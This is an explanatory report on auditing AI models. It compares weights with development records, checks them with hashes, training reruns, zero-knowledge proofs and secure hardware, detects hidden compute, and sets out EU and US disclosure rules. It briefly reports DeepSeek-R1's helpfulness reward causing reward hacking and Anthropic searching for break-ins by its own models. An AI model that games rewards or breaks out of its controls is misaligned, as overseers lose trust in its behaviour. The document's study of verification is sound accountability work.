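Published figures suggest that the rule somewhat underestimates training time. Ettinger and colleagues report that each processor handled 7,700 tokens per second when they trained the Olmo 3 model of this size. At that speed, its 5.93 trillion tokens would take about 214,000 processor-hours, a fifth more than the rule predicts, presumably because 6ND leaves out some of the work. Crashes add more time. At the reported speed, the main run of the 32-billion-weight model should have taken about 780,000 processor-hours, but it took about 977,000.

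| Training | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, by the rule | 175,000 | $350,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, main run, from its reported speed | 214,000 | $428,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, start to finish | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $5.58 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, starting from V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The R1 figure, which comes from the developer's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), leaves out the company's preparatory experiments on a smaller model. None of the figures in the table covers the research behind the recipe.

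A few hundred thousand dollars is a lot for a consumer organisation but very little for a regulator investigating a large company. These models are small by current standards, though, and rerunning the training of a frontier model would cost far more. A regulator could pay for that only in an exceptional case, and the rerun would produce a sibling of the original model. The regulator could learn something from shorter runs. Chang and colleagues cite ten training runs of a 7-billion-weight model that differed only in the seed and took about 15,000 hours each on older processors.

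Records are rarely complete, so money isn't the only obstacle. Marin's Bison run used an old copy of the data, so anyone who ran the team's corrected code on fresh data would have trained a different model. Even the Olmo team's records have gaps. For the smallest Olmo 2 model, the team documented which of several data orders it chose for the release. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compared digital fingerprints of the files and found that the released model did not match the last checkpoint from that data order. The mismatch may explain some differences in the model's performance at the start of the later training stages. Outsiders noticed the mismatch only because the team had published the checkpoints as well as the documentation.

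### What the weights leave out

The claim that nobody can work out the full record from the weights is much better supported. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. If it was trained on six trillion tokens of about 4 bytes each, the training text takes up about 24 terabytes. Even if the weights stored nothing but that text, they could hold less than 0.06% of it uncompressed.

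This calculation overstates the gap because text compresses well. If a good program could shrink the text to a tenth of its size, the weights could hold about 0.6% of it. Even without compression, fourteen gigabytes is enough for roughly 28,000 novels of half a megabyte each. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that the weights contain a particular book, and outsiders do recover some passages from weights.

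The calculation also fails for the small datasets used in the later stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, which comes to about 17 gigabytes. At one byte each, R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes, almost forty times the size of that dataset. Nothing in training makes a model store a full copy of its data, but the size of the file doesn't rule that out.

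A better reason to accept the claim is that different records can lead to the same weights. In the original loan network, each adjustment is the learning rate multiplied by the gradient. If the bank doubles every penalty and halves the learning rate, it ends up with the same two weights, and inspecting them could not show which settings it used. The final weights also contain no trace of abandoned runs or of a test the bank carried out before release, whether it acted on the result or ignored it.

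The full development record contains more information than the weights, even though rerunning the training would produce only a similar model. If the training text compresses to 2.4 terabytes, the record would contain about 170 times as much information as the 14-gigabyte weights file, even if it revealed nothing about the weights. This is simply because the record is so large, and it doesn't show that the record is more useful. The refused applicant might need exactly the 14 gigabytes that are missing.

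Even an exact rerun would also take a lot of computation, so an auditor who has the record may still want the weights. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but someone who has the number may still pay for the factors because working them out can take an enormous amount of computation.

### Two auditors, eight questions

Suppose the bank uses a large neural network to decide on loans. One auditor gets only the network's weights and architecture. Another gets only the development record, without checkpoints, and has the resources for a few reruns.

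| Question | Auditor with the weights | Auditor with the record |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model decide about this application? | Can run it and see | Can see only what a sibling decides |
| How did it reach the decision? | Can partly work it out | Knows which facts went in |
| Is this the model that the bank is using? | Can compare its decisions with the bank's | Can't tell |
| Did the developer train on a certain book? | Can sometimes tell, if the model memorised it | Can search for it |
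| What did training reward? | Has to guess from behaviour | Can read the objective |
| When did a fault appear? | Can't tell | Can narrow it down, if the logs include the right tests |
| Did the developer know about the fault before release? | Can't tell | Can sometimes tell from test results |
| Could chance have changed the decision? | Can't tell | Can train several siblings and compare |

The auditor with the record does better on five of the eight questions, but that score depends on which questions are on the list. The record is better for finding out where the model's behaviour came from and how the developer acted. The weights are better for finding out what the model does, which is the first concern of most people affected by a model.

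Cen and Alur prioritize access to the trained model for this reason. Of the four kinds of access they compare, only this one avoids the problem of model multiplicity, because the auditor examines the model that people will face. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the model. They also think that auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, since a standard audit can't be adapted to the details of every system.

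That is reasonable for a routine check of many companies' hiring software. It is less convincing when an investigator knows one system has a serious fault and wants to find out who is responsible. Cen and Alur accept that the trained model can't show the developers' process or reasoning, and they point out that much of American law takes intent into account.

Some answers require both the weights and the development record. For example, an auditor would need both to tell the woman with a high income and a new job that the bank refused her because of an accident of training. The auditor would use the weights to find out why this model refused her, and the record to find out that sibling models give different decisions on her application.

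### What outsiders did with Olmo 3

Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 offer a real comparison, although neither isolates one kind of disclosure. Olmo 3 came with its weights as well as the full development record, and DeepSeek published a detailed report along with R1's weights.

The Allen Institute for AI had released full records before. Its first model, described in *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints, the complete logs, and tools that show which data the model was trained on at each step. For Olmo 3, the institute released data, code and checkpoints for every stage. It also published a sample of 150 billion tokens from the pretraining mix for people who can't afford to train on the full 6 trillion. Training a 7-billion-weight model on the sample would take about 4,400 processor-hours by the 6ND rule and cost under $9,000.

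Outsiders have used the record to trace faults to a stage of training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studies whether models notice warning signs in a source, such as an incoherent description of the method or made-up statistics. The paper tested Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and after two rounds of reinforcement learning. On the paper's scale, zero means a model can't tell good sources from bad ones. For descriptions of methods, Olmo 3 scored 0.44 after fine-tuning, fell to 0.39, and ended at 0.61. For statistics, it scored 0.02 after fine-tuning and only 0.06 at the end.

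Someone with only the final weights would find that the model accepts numbers too readily and might blame reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers but not doubt about sources. The earlier versions rule that out, because they had the same fault before reinforcement learning began. They don't show whether the fault came from the fine-tuning examples or from pretraining, but an outsider could investigate that, since the fine-tuning data and the base model are both public.

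The record also lets outsiders rerun part of training with one change and observe the effect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) studies what evidence a text leaves in a model that trained on it. The researchers took the smallest Olmo 2 model at the end of its first stage, after 4 trillion tokens, together with its optimiser state. They reran the middle stage with the developer's own configuration file, changing little besides file locations and how often to save checkpoints. The model read the original data in the original order, except where the researchers had swapped in other text. They therefore knew exactly which passages the model had seen, and could compare the model with a control.

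Starting from the checkpoint avoided a first stage that would have taken roughly 17,000 processor-hours by the 6ND rule. It also removed much of the sibling problem, because the model shared most of its training with the original. The best practical argument for the record is probably that many people who will never repeat a whole training run have the resources to repeat a small part of one with a single change.

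### What outsiders did with DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, an existing base model, and published R1's weights but not its training data. According to the European Open Source AI Index, DeepSeek also withheld the 1.5 million instructions it used for an earlier assistant built on the same base. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, could not find the code for filtering the data and training the model, and called that code the "secret sauce".

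The report fills some of these gaps by explaining what DeepSeek rewarded. In maths and programming, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. An early version, R1-Zero, tended to mix English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the model's programming score. DeepSeek also reports that its helpfulness reward led to reward hacking when training went on too long, so it used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage.

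Nobody could have learned this from the weights. R1's reasoning sounds like a person thinking aloud, a style that DeepSeek asked for. The report lists the principles for the examples that R1 trained on, including short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and starting with what the user really needs. Someone with only the weights could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had discovered this style through trial and error.

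Readers can't answer every question of this kind from the report. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" was rare at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek suggests that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages. But at step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that answers became much longer at that point. Some of the increase in "wait" may therefore come from the higher limit. Checkpoints from just before and after the change would help settle this, as would a rerun with the old limit, but DeepSeek released no checkpoints from the run.

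Outsiders learned a lot from R1 anyway. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) studied its reasoning in detail, which it could not do for OpenAI's competing model o1, because OpenAI keeps that model's reasoning private. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) used activation patching on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. This requires the weights but not the training data. However, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* acknowledges that the causes of some of R1's behaviour are difficult to understand because DeepSeek keeps its data secret.

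### What Open R1 rebuilt

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, set out to rebuild the missing parts. Hugging Face's *Open R1* divides the work into three steps:

- Train small models on R1's answers, as DeepSeek had done.
- Repeat the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which would probably require new datasets for maths, reasoning and code.
- Repeat the whole path from a base model to a finished reasoning model.

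The project completed the first step in May 2025. It collected 350,000 checked answers from R1 and used them to train a model with 7 billion weights. This model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's small model on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of maths problems, it scored 89.0 and DeepSeek's scored 93.5. Hugging Face wrote its training instructions for a single machine with eight processors, so a university department could follow them.

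This success doesn't show that outsiders could reproduce R1, because the new model learned from R1's answers. The other two steps would have tested whether someone could build a similar model from DeepSeek's description, but in May 2026 the project's page still listed only the first step as complete. Missing data may be the reason, but the team may also have lost interest as better models came out.

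The weights were enough to check DeepSeek's test results. Hugging Face retested six of DeepSeek's small models and got similar scores on most benchmarks. The largest gap was on a maths competition, where one model scored 63.0 and DeepSeek had reported 70.0. That test has only 30 problems, so seven points is about two problems. Hugging Face also had to guess how many answers DeepSeek had averaged for each benchmark, because the report didn't specify this until a later version.

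R1's release let outsiders measure a strong model, study its internal activity and copy its abilities cheaply. Olmo's release also let them find out when a behaviour appeared and test what caused it. The number of studies of each model is a poor measure of the artefacts' value, because R1 was famous and people would have studied it with almost any level of access.

### Which a competitor would choose

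Mistral, a French developer, releases models that anyone can download but keeps its training datasets and "training logic" private. It says this is to protect its intellectual property. Copyright worries could explain the secrecy about data, but not about training methods.

Whether a rival gains more from the weights or the full development record depends partly on its budget, because the weights give it the current model while the record helps it build the next one. Suppose a company with $100 million to spend on computing wants to compete with the developer of a 7-billion-weight model. The weights would save it a training run that costs about $350,000, or 0.35% of its budget. The record could save it many of the experiments it would otherwise pay for, and developers spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs.

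A start-up with $100,000 would instead choose the weights. It can't afford the $350,000 rerun, so it couldn't use the record to produce a model. With the weights, it could have a product the same day and spend its money adapting that product to customers. It could still use parts of the record, such as a data filter for its own fine-tuning.

Training a large model takes weeks, so a rival that needs a product next week will want the weights even if it could easily pay to rerun the training. A rival that can't legally or practically get the data will also want the weights, because a recipe that depends on, for example, a company's private customer conversations is of limited use without those conversations.

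Many rivals would prefer a combination of the base model's weights and a full record of the last stages of training. Training V3 cost about $5.6 million in computing, and turning it into R1 cost another $294,000, or 5% of the total. A rival with both V3's weights and the record could therefore try to build its own R1 for that 5%. With the record but no base model, it would first have to train or find one. DeepSeek gave away V3's weights and described the last stages in its report, so its rivals got much of this combination for free. They still had to collect their own data and write their own training code.

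## Checking that disclosed artefacts are genuine and complete

Comparing the record with the weights makes sense only if both are genuine. Suppose the bank gives an auditor the weights of its loan network and a full development record. The bank could have trained the network on other data and supplied the record of a cleaner training run. It could show the auditor one network and use another for its customers. Or it could hand over only genuine material but leave out a second copy of the network whose outputs differed from the first's.

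The bank is making three separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

| Claim | What can support it | What the bank could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| This record produced these weights | Rerunning parts of the training, or a mathematical proof | That customers get their decisions from another network |
| These weights make the bank's decisions | Comparing real decisions with the network's, or a signed report from the computer that runs it | That it trained the network on data missing from the record |
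| Nothing relevant is missing | An account of all the bank's computing, interviews, whistleblowers | Anything that left no trace and that nobody reports |

A developer can also get such a claim wrong by accident. Outsiders compared digital fingerprints of the files and discovered that the smallest Olmo 2 model didn't match its documentation. Such fingerprints can also guard against dishonesty.

### Fingerprints published in advance

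A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 64 characters long with the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit itself to a file's contents without revealing them:

1. Before training, the developer hashes the data and settings and publishes the hash with a date.
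2. Whenever it saves a checkpoint, it hashes the checkpoint together with the previous hash and publishes the result. It then can't replace or remove a checkpoint without changing every later hash.
3. When training ends, it publishes the hash of the final weights.
4. Months later, an auditor asks for the data and some checkpoints. The developer hands them over in confidence, and the auditor hashes them and compares the results with the published hashes.

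If the hashes match, the developer fixed the contents before it knew what the auditor would ask for. Rivals who see only the hashes learn nothing, unless the contents are easy to guess. If a file contained only "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

A developer can prove that one document was in a dataset without revealing the whole dataset. It can hash each document, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single hash remains. For a million documents, the proof consists of the document and 20 hashes, from which the auditor can recalculate the final hash.

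These checks depend on the hash function being secure. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they announced in December 2026 don't affect the American post-quantum standards. One of those standards is built from hash functions, so common hash functions are presumably still safe.

A commitment doesn't show that the developer used the file. The bank could publish the hash of a dataset with no problems and train on another. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reduces this risk by having a separate platform run the training. An engineer submits the data, model and settings, and the platform trains the model and signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. The auditor then has to trust the platform's operator rather than the engineer.

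### Rerunning parts of the training

An auditor can check disclosed training records by repeating some of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this as a way to settle who owns a model. The developer logs checkpoints, the examples used between them, and signatures of the data. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first of each pair on the logged examples, and checks whether the result is close to the second.

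It will seldom be identical, because of rounding. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition for a valid log:

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is one checkpoint, θᵢ₊₁ is the next, xᵢ is the data used between them, g is the training procedure, d is a measure of distance, and ε is the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a training log by working backwards from the final weights would take at least as much computation as honest training. Later researchers found weaknesses in their scheme. It also wasn't designed for a developer willing to spend more on a false log than it spent on the model. A company facing a large fine might do this.

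In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set the stricter goal of showing which data produced the weights, even if the developer has a lot of computing power. They call this proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the verifier the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.

The protocol ties the random seed to the data. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a random number of its choice, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer changes even one word of a document, the seed and the order change, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints. This makes it very hard to invent an innocent-looking dataset after training.

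To compare a rerun with the log, Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the two results by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. Suppose a network with two weights starts a segment at (0, 0) and is logged as ending at (3, 4), a distance of 5. If the rerun ends at (3, 4.1), the error is about 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02. If it ends at (4, 3), the error is about 1.4 ÷ 5 = 0.28. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.05 would accept the first result and reject the second. She would reject honest developers if her tolerance were much lower and miss small lies if it were much higher.

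Retraining takes a lot of computation, so the protocol also has a less demanding test that the verifier can apply to every segment. A model usually predicts text slightly better just after training on it. If the average error on held-out text is 3.2 and the error on a document is 2.9, the difference of 0.3 suggests that the model has partly memorised the document. For genuine logs, this difference was on average largest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that contained the document. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training did. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the memorisation pattern also appeared in Pythia models with up to a billion weights.

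Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't reliably detect a small amount of undeclared data. It therefore wouldn't help the novelist who suspects that a developer secretly added her book to the training data, or detect a planted behaviour that takes only a few examples to train. They also acknowledge that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't commit in advance to data that the model will generate during training. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning now does so much to shape a model's behaviour.

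### How many segments to check

If a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier reruns k of them at random, her chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The same formula gives the chance of finding a rare image in a sample of LAION-5B.

| False segments | 60 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 45% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 95% |

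Checking sixty segments of a training run is enough to find widespread cheating, however long the run was. It will probably miss a developer that falsified one segment in a thousand, and for some purposes falsifying one segment is enough. The verifier has to choose which segments to check after the developer has committed to all of them, because otherwise the developer could falsify only the segments that won't be checked.

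A 6% chance of detection may still deter a company. If lying would save it $1 million and getting caught would cost it $100 million, the expected penalty is $6 million. This works only if detection is certain to lead to the penalty, and a check that tolerates small numerical differences lets the company blame rounding.

### Training that repeats exactly

If training always gave exactly the same bits, the verifier could compare hashes without needing a tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical bits on three types of NVIDIA processor when training a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. They calculated with extra digits and then rounded. This removes most differences, but if one processor gets 0.23449 and another 0.23451, rounding to three decimal places gives 0.234 and 0.235. The trainer therefore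 records which way it rounded in borderline cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

Donaghy and colleagues extended this to a full pretraining run with Open-1B, the model with 1.6 billion weights that anyone can retrain bit for bit. They published a hash for each of the run's 80,957 steps and a checkpoint for every hundred. Hashing took about 6 of each step's roughly 28 seconds. They want many independent auditors to check different steps so that the audits together cover the whole run.

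At the reported speeds, one of the processors used for training would need about 15 minutes to repeat a step. Rerunning 60 of the roughly 810 segments between checkpoints would take about 1,500 processor-hours, or $3,000 at $2 an hour. Rerunning every segment would cost far more, and the volunteers would have to coordinate. If they picked steps at random, they would still miss about 37% of them after 81,000 checks, which is about the total number of steps.

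Exact repetition may also take less computation now than it did for Open-1B. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a new format that stores numbers in 4 bits. These numbers have so few digits that the hardware can often add their products without rounding, and then the order of addition doesn't matter. The system checks when this holds and does a slower, exact calculation when it doesn't. It trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps and got identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors. On models with 8 to 14 billion weights, it added 12% to 61% to the time per step for larger inputs. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a full pretraining run.

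An exact rerun proves only what the computer did with the data. If a datasheet wrongly attributes the fine-tuning examples to people when another model wrote them, every hash will still match.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Rerunning training also means showing the data and checkpoints to the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it.

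Such proofs use the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than calculating it. Suppose a developer claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, A and B, and got C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3], C = [4 6; 10 13]

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies B by them to get (2, 7). Multiplying A by that gives (16, 34). Multiplying C by 1 and 2 should give the same result, but it gives (16, 36), so C is wrong. Its last entry should be 12. For tables with a thousand rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for repeating the full calculation. A zero-knowledge proof uses similar random challenges, but the developer answers them about numbers it has committed to and keeps hidden.

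Checking a proof takes at most a few seconds, but making one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the main systems. Proving that a model with 13 billion weights processed a 2,048-token text correctly takes almost 15 minutes. The largest model in the comparison, Gemma 4, has 31 billion weights, and the company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for it. The systems use different hardware and security settings, so their speeds aren't directly comparable.

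Proofs of training are less advanced. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. This is practical for a short run, since proving 1,000 steps would take less than three days, but not for pretraining. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image network. At that speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training had would take more than two years.

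Liang and colleagues prove a model's test result instead of its training. The developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. The developer then proves how well the checkpoint did on those texts. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. An auditor could use this to confirm a published score without seeing the weights, but she would learn nothing about the training data.

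### Secure hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what runs there. When the system starts, the hardware measures the software and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider compares this measurement with that of the software she expects. The weights, the users' questions and the model's answers are encrypted whenever they are outside the protected area.

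This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting the link between the processors adds less than 7% overhead when running a model with 8 billion weights, and almost none with 70 billion. But it also notes that manufacturers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed. That trade is reasonable for a hospital that rents computers in someone else's building, but less reassuring to an auditor when the developer she is checking owns the building and so has physical access to the computers.

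Older graphics processors lack these features. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes running the heavy computation on them and having a small protected processor repeat random samples of it. As with other random sampling, this is better at detecting widespread cheating than a single false step.

Auditors have little experience using secure hardware on real products. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system in which neither side sees the other's secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

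### Whether the audited model is the one in use

Even perfect proof of how a developer trained a model does not show that customers are using that model. If an auditor has the weights, the simplest check is to give the same questions to the public service and to the model she was given, then compare the answers.

Language models choose words partly at random, so a customer checking which model a service runs has to compare many answers. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a test that needs about ten answers per question and detected a range of changes to a model, with a median success rate of 77.4%. It is the only such method in the review that customers can use without the company's help, though they still need a copy of the weights. If the model is closed, they can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal that something changed.

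Honest companies also differ in how they run a model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that they choose the amount of randomness, the hidden instructions and other settings, usually without documenting them. A test that compares the service with only one set-up could mistake a legitimate choice of settings for a different model.

A dishonest company might also switch models for only some requests. Suppose the bank uses another network for 5% of applicants, and the two networks disagree on 10% of applications. Each test application then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the switch, so 60 would have only a 26% chance of exposing it. The auditor would need about 600 test applications to reach 95%, and they would have to look like ordinary customers' applications.

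If the company cooperates, the auditor can check individual answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the company records the model's internal activity at several points for each request and hashes it. The customer picks a block of layers, reruns it inside secure hardware and compares the results, which would differ if the company had used a different model. The auditor would also need evidence about the filters and instructions around the model, because they can change an answer as much as the weights do.

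### Finding what the developer left out

Every check so far starts from something the developer declared. An auditor also needs to know that the company hasn't left out anything that would change her conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this the "completeness problem" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Small actions can matter a great deal, and the paper's examples are disabling a safety feature and carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

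Hashes help a little, because they stop a developer from deleting part of a chain it has already published. But they can't reveal a training run that the developer never added to the chain. Omissions can also be accidental. For example, Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts when it first searched for break-ins by its models.

For large hidden training runs, the most promising evidence is compute accounting. The auditor works out how much computing the company's processors could have done and subtracts the work the company can account for. A data centre with 10,000 processors provides 21.6 million processor-hours in 90 days. If the company can account for 93% of them, the remaining 1.5 million are enough to train the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took 147,000 processor-hours, less than 0.7% of the total, and a company could hide that much among repairs and idle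 time. Compute accounting can therefore limit the size of a secret model trained from scratch, but it is poor at detecting secret fine-tuning.

Besides the company's own figures, the auditor can use power consumption, which reveals large clusters and roughly how much computing they do. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power use can't distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate simulation, without further evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) approaches this problem by comparing a processor's electrical current with recordings of declared work. Anything unfamiliar triggers an alarm, so the company would have to declare everything it runs, including harmless work. The paper adds that power readings put a much tighter limit on hidden computing if the auditor can also rerun the declared work.

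Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would hash all of this data. The auditor would receive only the hashes, but could later demand the contents of a random sample and examine them in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would give her a 96% chance of detecting this. The device would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it wouldn't help with a second building that the auditor doesn't know exists.

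Interviews can fill some of these gaps. An auditor can ask engineers separately which runs they worked on, then look for those runs in the logs. She can also ask why a setting changed or who decided to drop a test, which she can't learn from hashes or power readings. Interviews work best for catching carelessness, since people who have agreed to hide something can also agree on their answers.

Whistleblowers are most useful when there is such an agreement. A whistleblower told the public about the five points Facebook gave to angry reactions, which an outside measurement probably would not have revealed. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for employees and rewards for people who report hidden computing or other serious omissions. Rewards can also attract false reports, but those are easier to dismiss if the company has kept a record that auditors can check.

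Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do better to withhold a log than to falsify it.

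## Who should see which artefact

A company's refusal to disclose an artefact counts against it only if the person asking had a good claim to see it. Nobody would blame a bank for refusing to send its loan-assessment network to a rival. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify the recipient as well as the artefact.

The table shows who could get which artefacts from the developer of a large commercial language model in early December 2026. "Required" means the developer must provide the artefact unprompted, "on demand" means the recipient has a legal power to ask for it, and "proposed" means researchers recommend sharing it but private auditors have no general right to it.

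| Artefact | Public | Business customers | Regulators | Auditors | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Required: a summary (EU, California) | Required: kinds of source, how the developer cleaned the data (EU) | On demand: a fuller description (EU) | Proposed: part or all of the data | On demand, if relevant to a case |
| Architecture | – | Required: about 20 words (EU) | On demand: design choices, source code (EU) | Proposed | On demand, if relevant |
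| Training code and settings | – | – | On demand: source code (EU) | Proposed | On demand, if relevant |
| Training history | – | – | On demand: main stages, length, computation (EU) | Proposed: samples of the logs, or detailed logs | On demand, if relevant |
| Weights | – | – | On demand (EU) | Proposed: partial or full access | On demand, if relevant |
| High-level explanations | Required: safety plans and reports (California, largest developers) | Required: intended uses (EU) | Required: reports of serious incidents (EU, California) | Proposed: unredacted safety documents | On demand, if relevant |

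In the EU, people affected by certain automated decisions also have a right to an explanation, which was the subject of the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case.

### The EU's documentation form

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains the most detailed official list of who gets what information, the *Model Documentation Form*. The code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must record everything listed on the form, though they can use another format.

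Developers must give business customers, the firms that build the model into their own products, their entries without being asked, and must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, its entries on request. National authorities must request entries through the AI Office. Every request must state its purpose and legal basis and cover only what the authority strictly needs. Everyone who receives an entry must keep trade secrets confidential.

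| Recipients | Entries |
|---|---|
| Customers, AI Office and national authorities | Names of the developer and model; release dates; any earlier model it builds on; general architecture; kinds of input and output; acceptable-use policy; intended uses; kinds of product it suits; types of training data and kinds of source; how the developer cleaned and processed the data |
| Customers only | How to connect the model to a product; hardware and software it needs |
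| Customers and AI Office | Maximum size of an input; any data or code that the developer has released |
| AI Office and national authorities | Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash; design choices in the model; stages of training, what training optimises for, and reasons for the main choices; how the developer obtained and selected the data; scope of the data; checks for illegal content and bias; energy used in training; computation needed to run the model |
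| Different detail for different recipients | Number of weights; distribution channels; licence; amount of data; length of training; computation used in training |

The large Olmo 3 model shows how much the detail can differ. The code exempts most models with a free, open licence, probably including this one, but its developers' figures are public. The computation here uses the 6ND rule.

| Entry | Customer | National authority | AI Office |
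|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 15–50 billion | 15–50 billion | 32 billion |
| Length of training | – | 1–3 months | 56 days |
| Computation used in training | – | About 10²⁴ operations | 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations |

A rival posing as a customer would learn little from being told a model's size and general architecture, because it could already estimate the size roughly from outside and nearly every developer uses a transformer.

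Honest customers also miss useful information, because only the authorities learn what training was meant to optimise for and which other models wrote the synthetic data. A firm that wants to use the model in a customer-service chatbot would benefit from knowing both, since they affect how the model responds to the firm's customers. The firm can request more information if it needs it to understand the model's abilities and limits. The developer then normally has 14 days to answer, but can protect its trade secrets.

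The form is also short, at about 3,000 words if a developer keeps to the recommended lengths, and customers get only about 1,100 of those. Even the AI Office's version contains no logs, checkpoints or abandoned runs, and it sets aside 200 words to explain the main training choices. An official could use it to decide what to ask next, but would need other evidence to check the answers.

### What the public gets

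The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The official template dates from 24 July 2025, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Developers sort their data into kinds such as web crawls, public datasets, private datasets from other companies, user data and synthetic data. For web crawls, they also list the top tenth of domain names by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. This is more specific than the summaries developers have published under California's AB 2013. An illustrator could see whether a big site that hosts her drawings was a major source, but her own small website would probably not be on the list.

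Two other American state laws concern safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ninety times as many as Olmo 3 used. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises those assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They can redact trade secrets if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

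New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, places similar requirements on similar companies but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a developer to release data, code or weights. The public gets high-level explanations and can't compare them with the internal documents, although California's five-year rule should let an investigator do so.

### What the European Commission can demand

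The European Commission can demand much more than the form. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Commission can require when it evaluates a general-purpose model. It can ask for access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The list doesn't mention training data or logs, but the Commission has a separate power to request documents and information.

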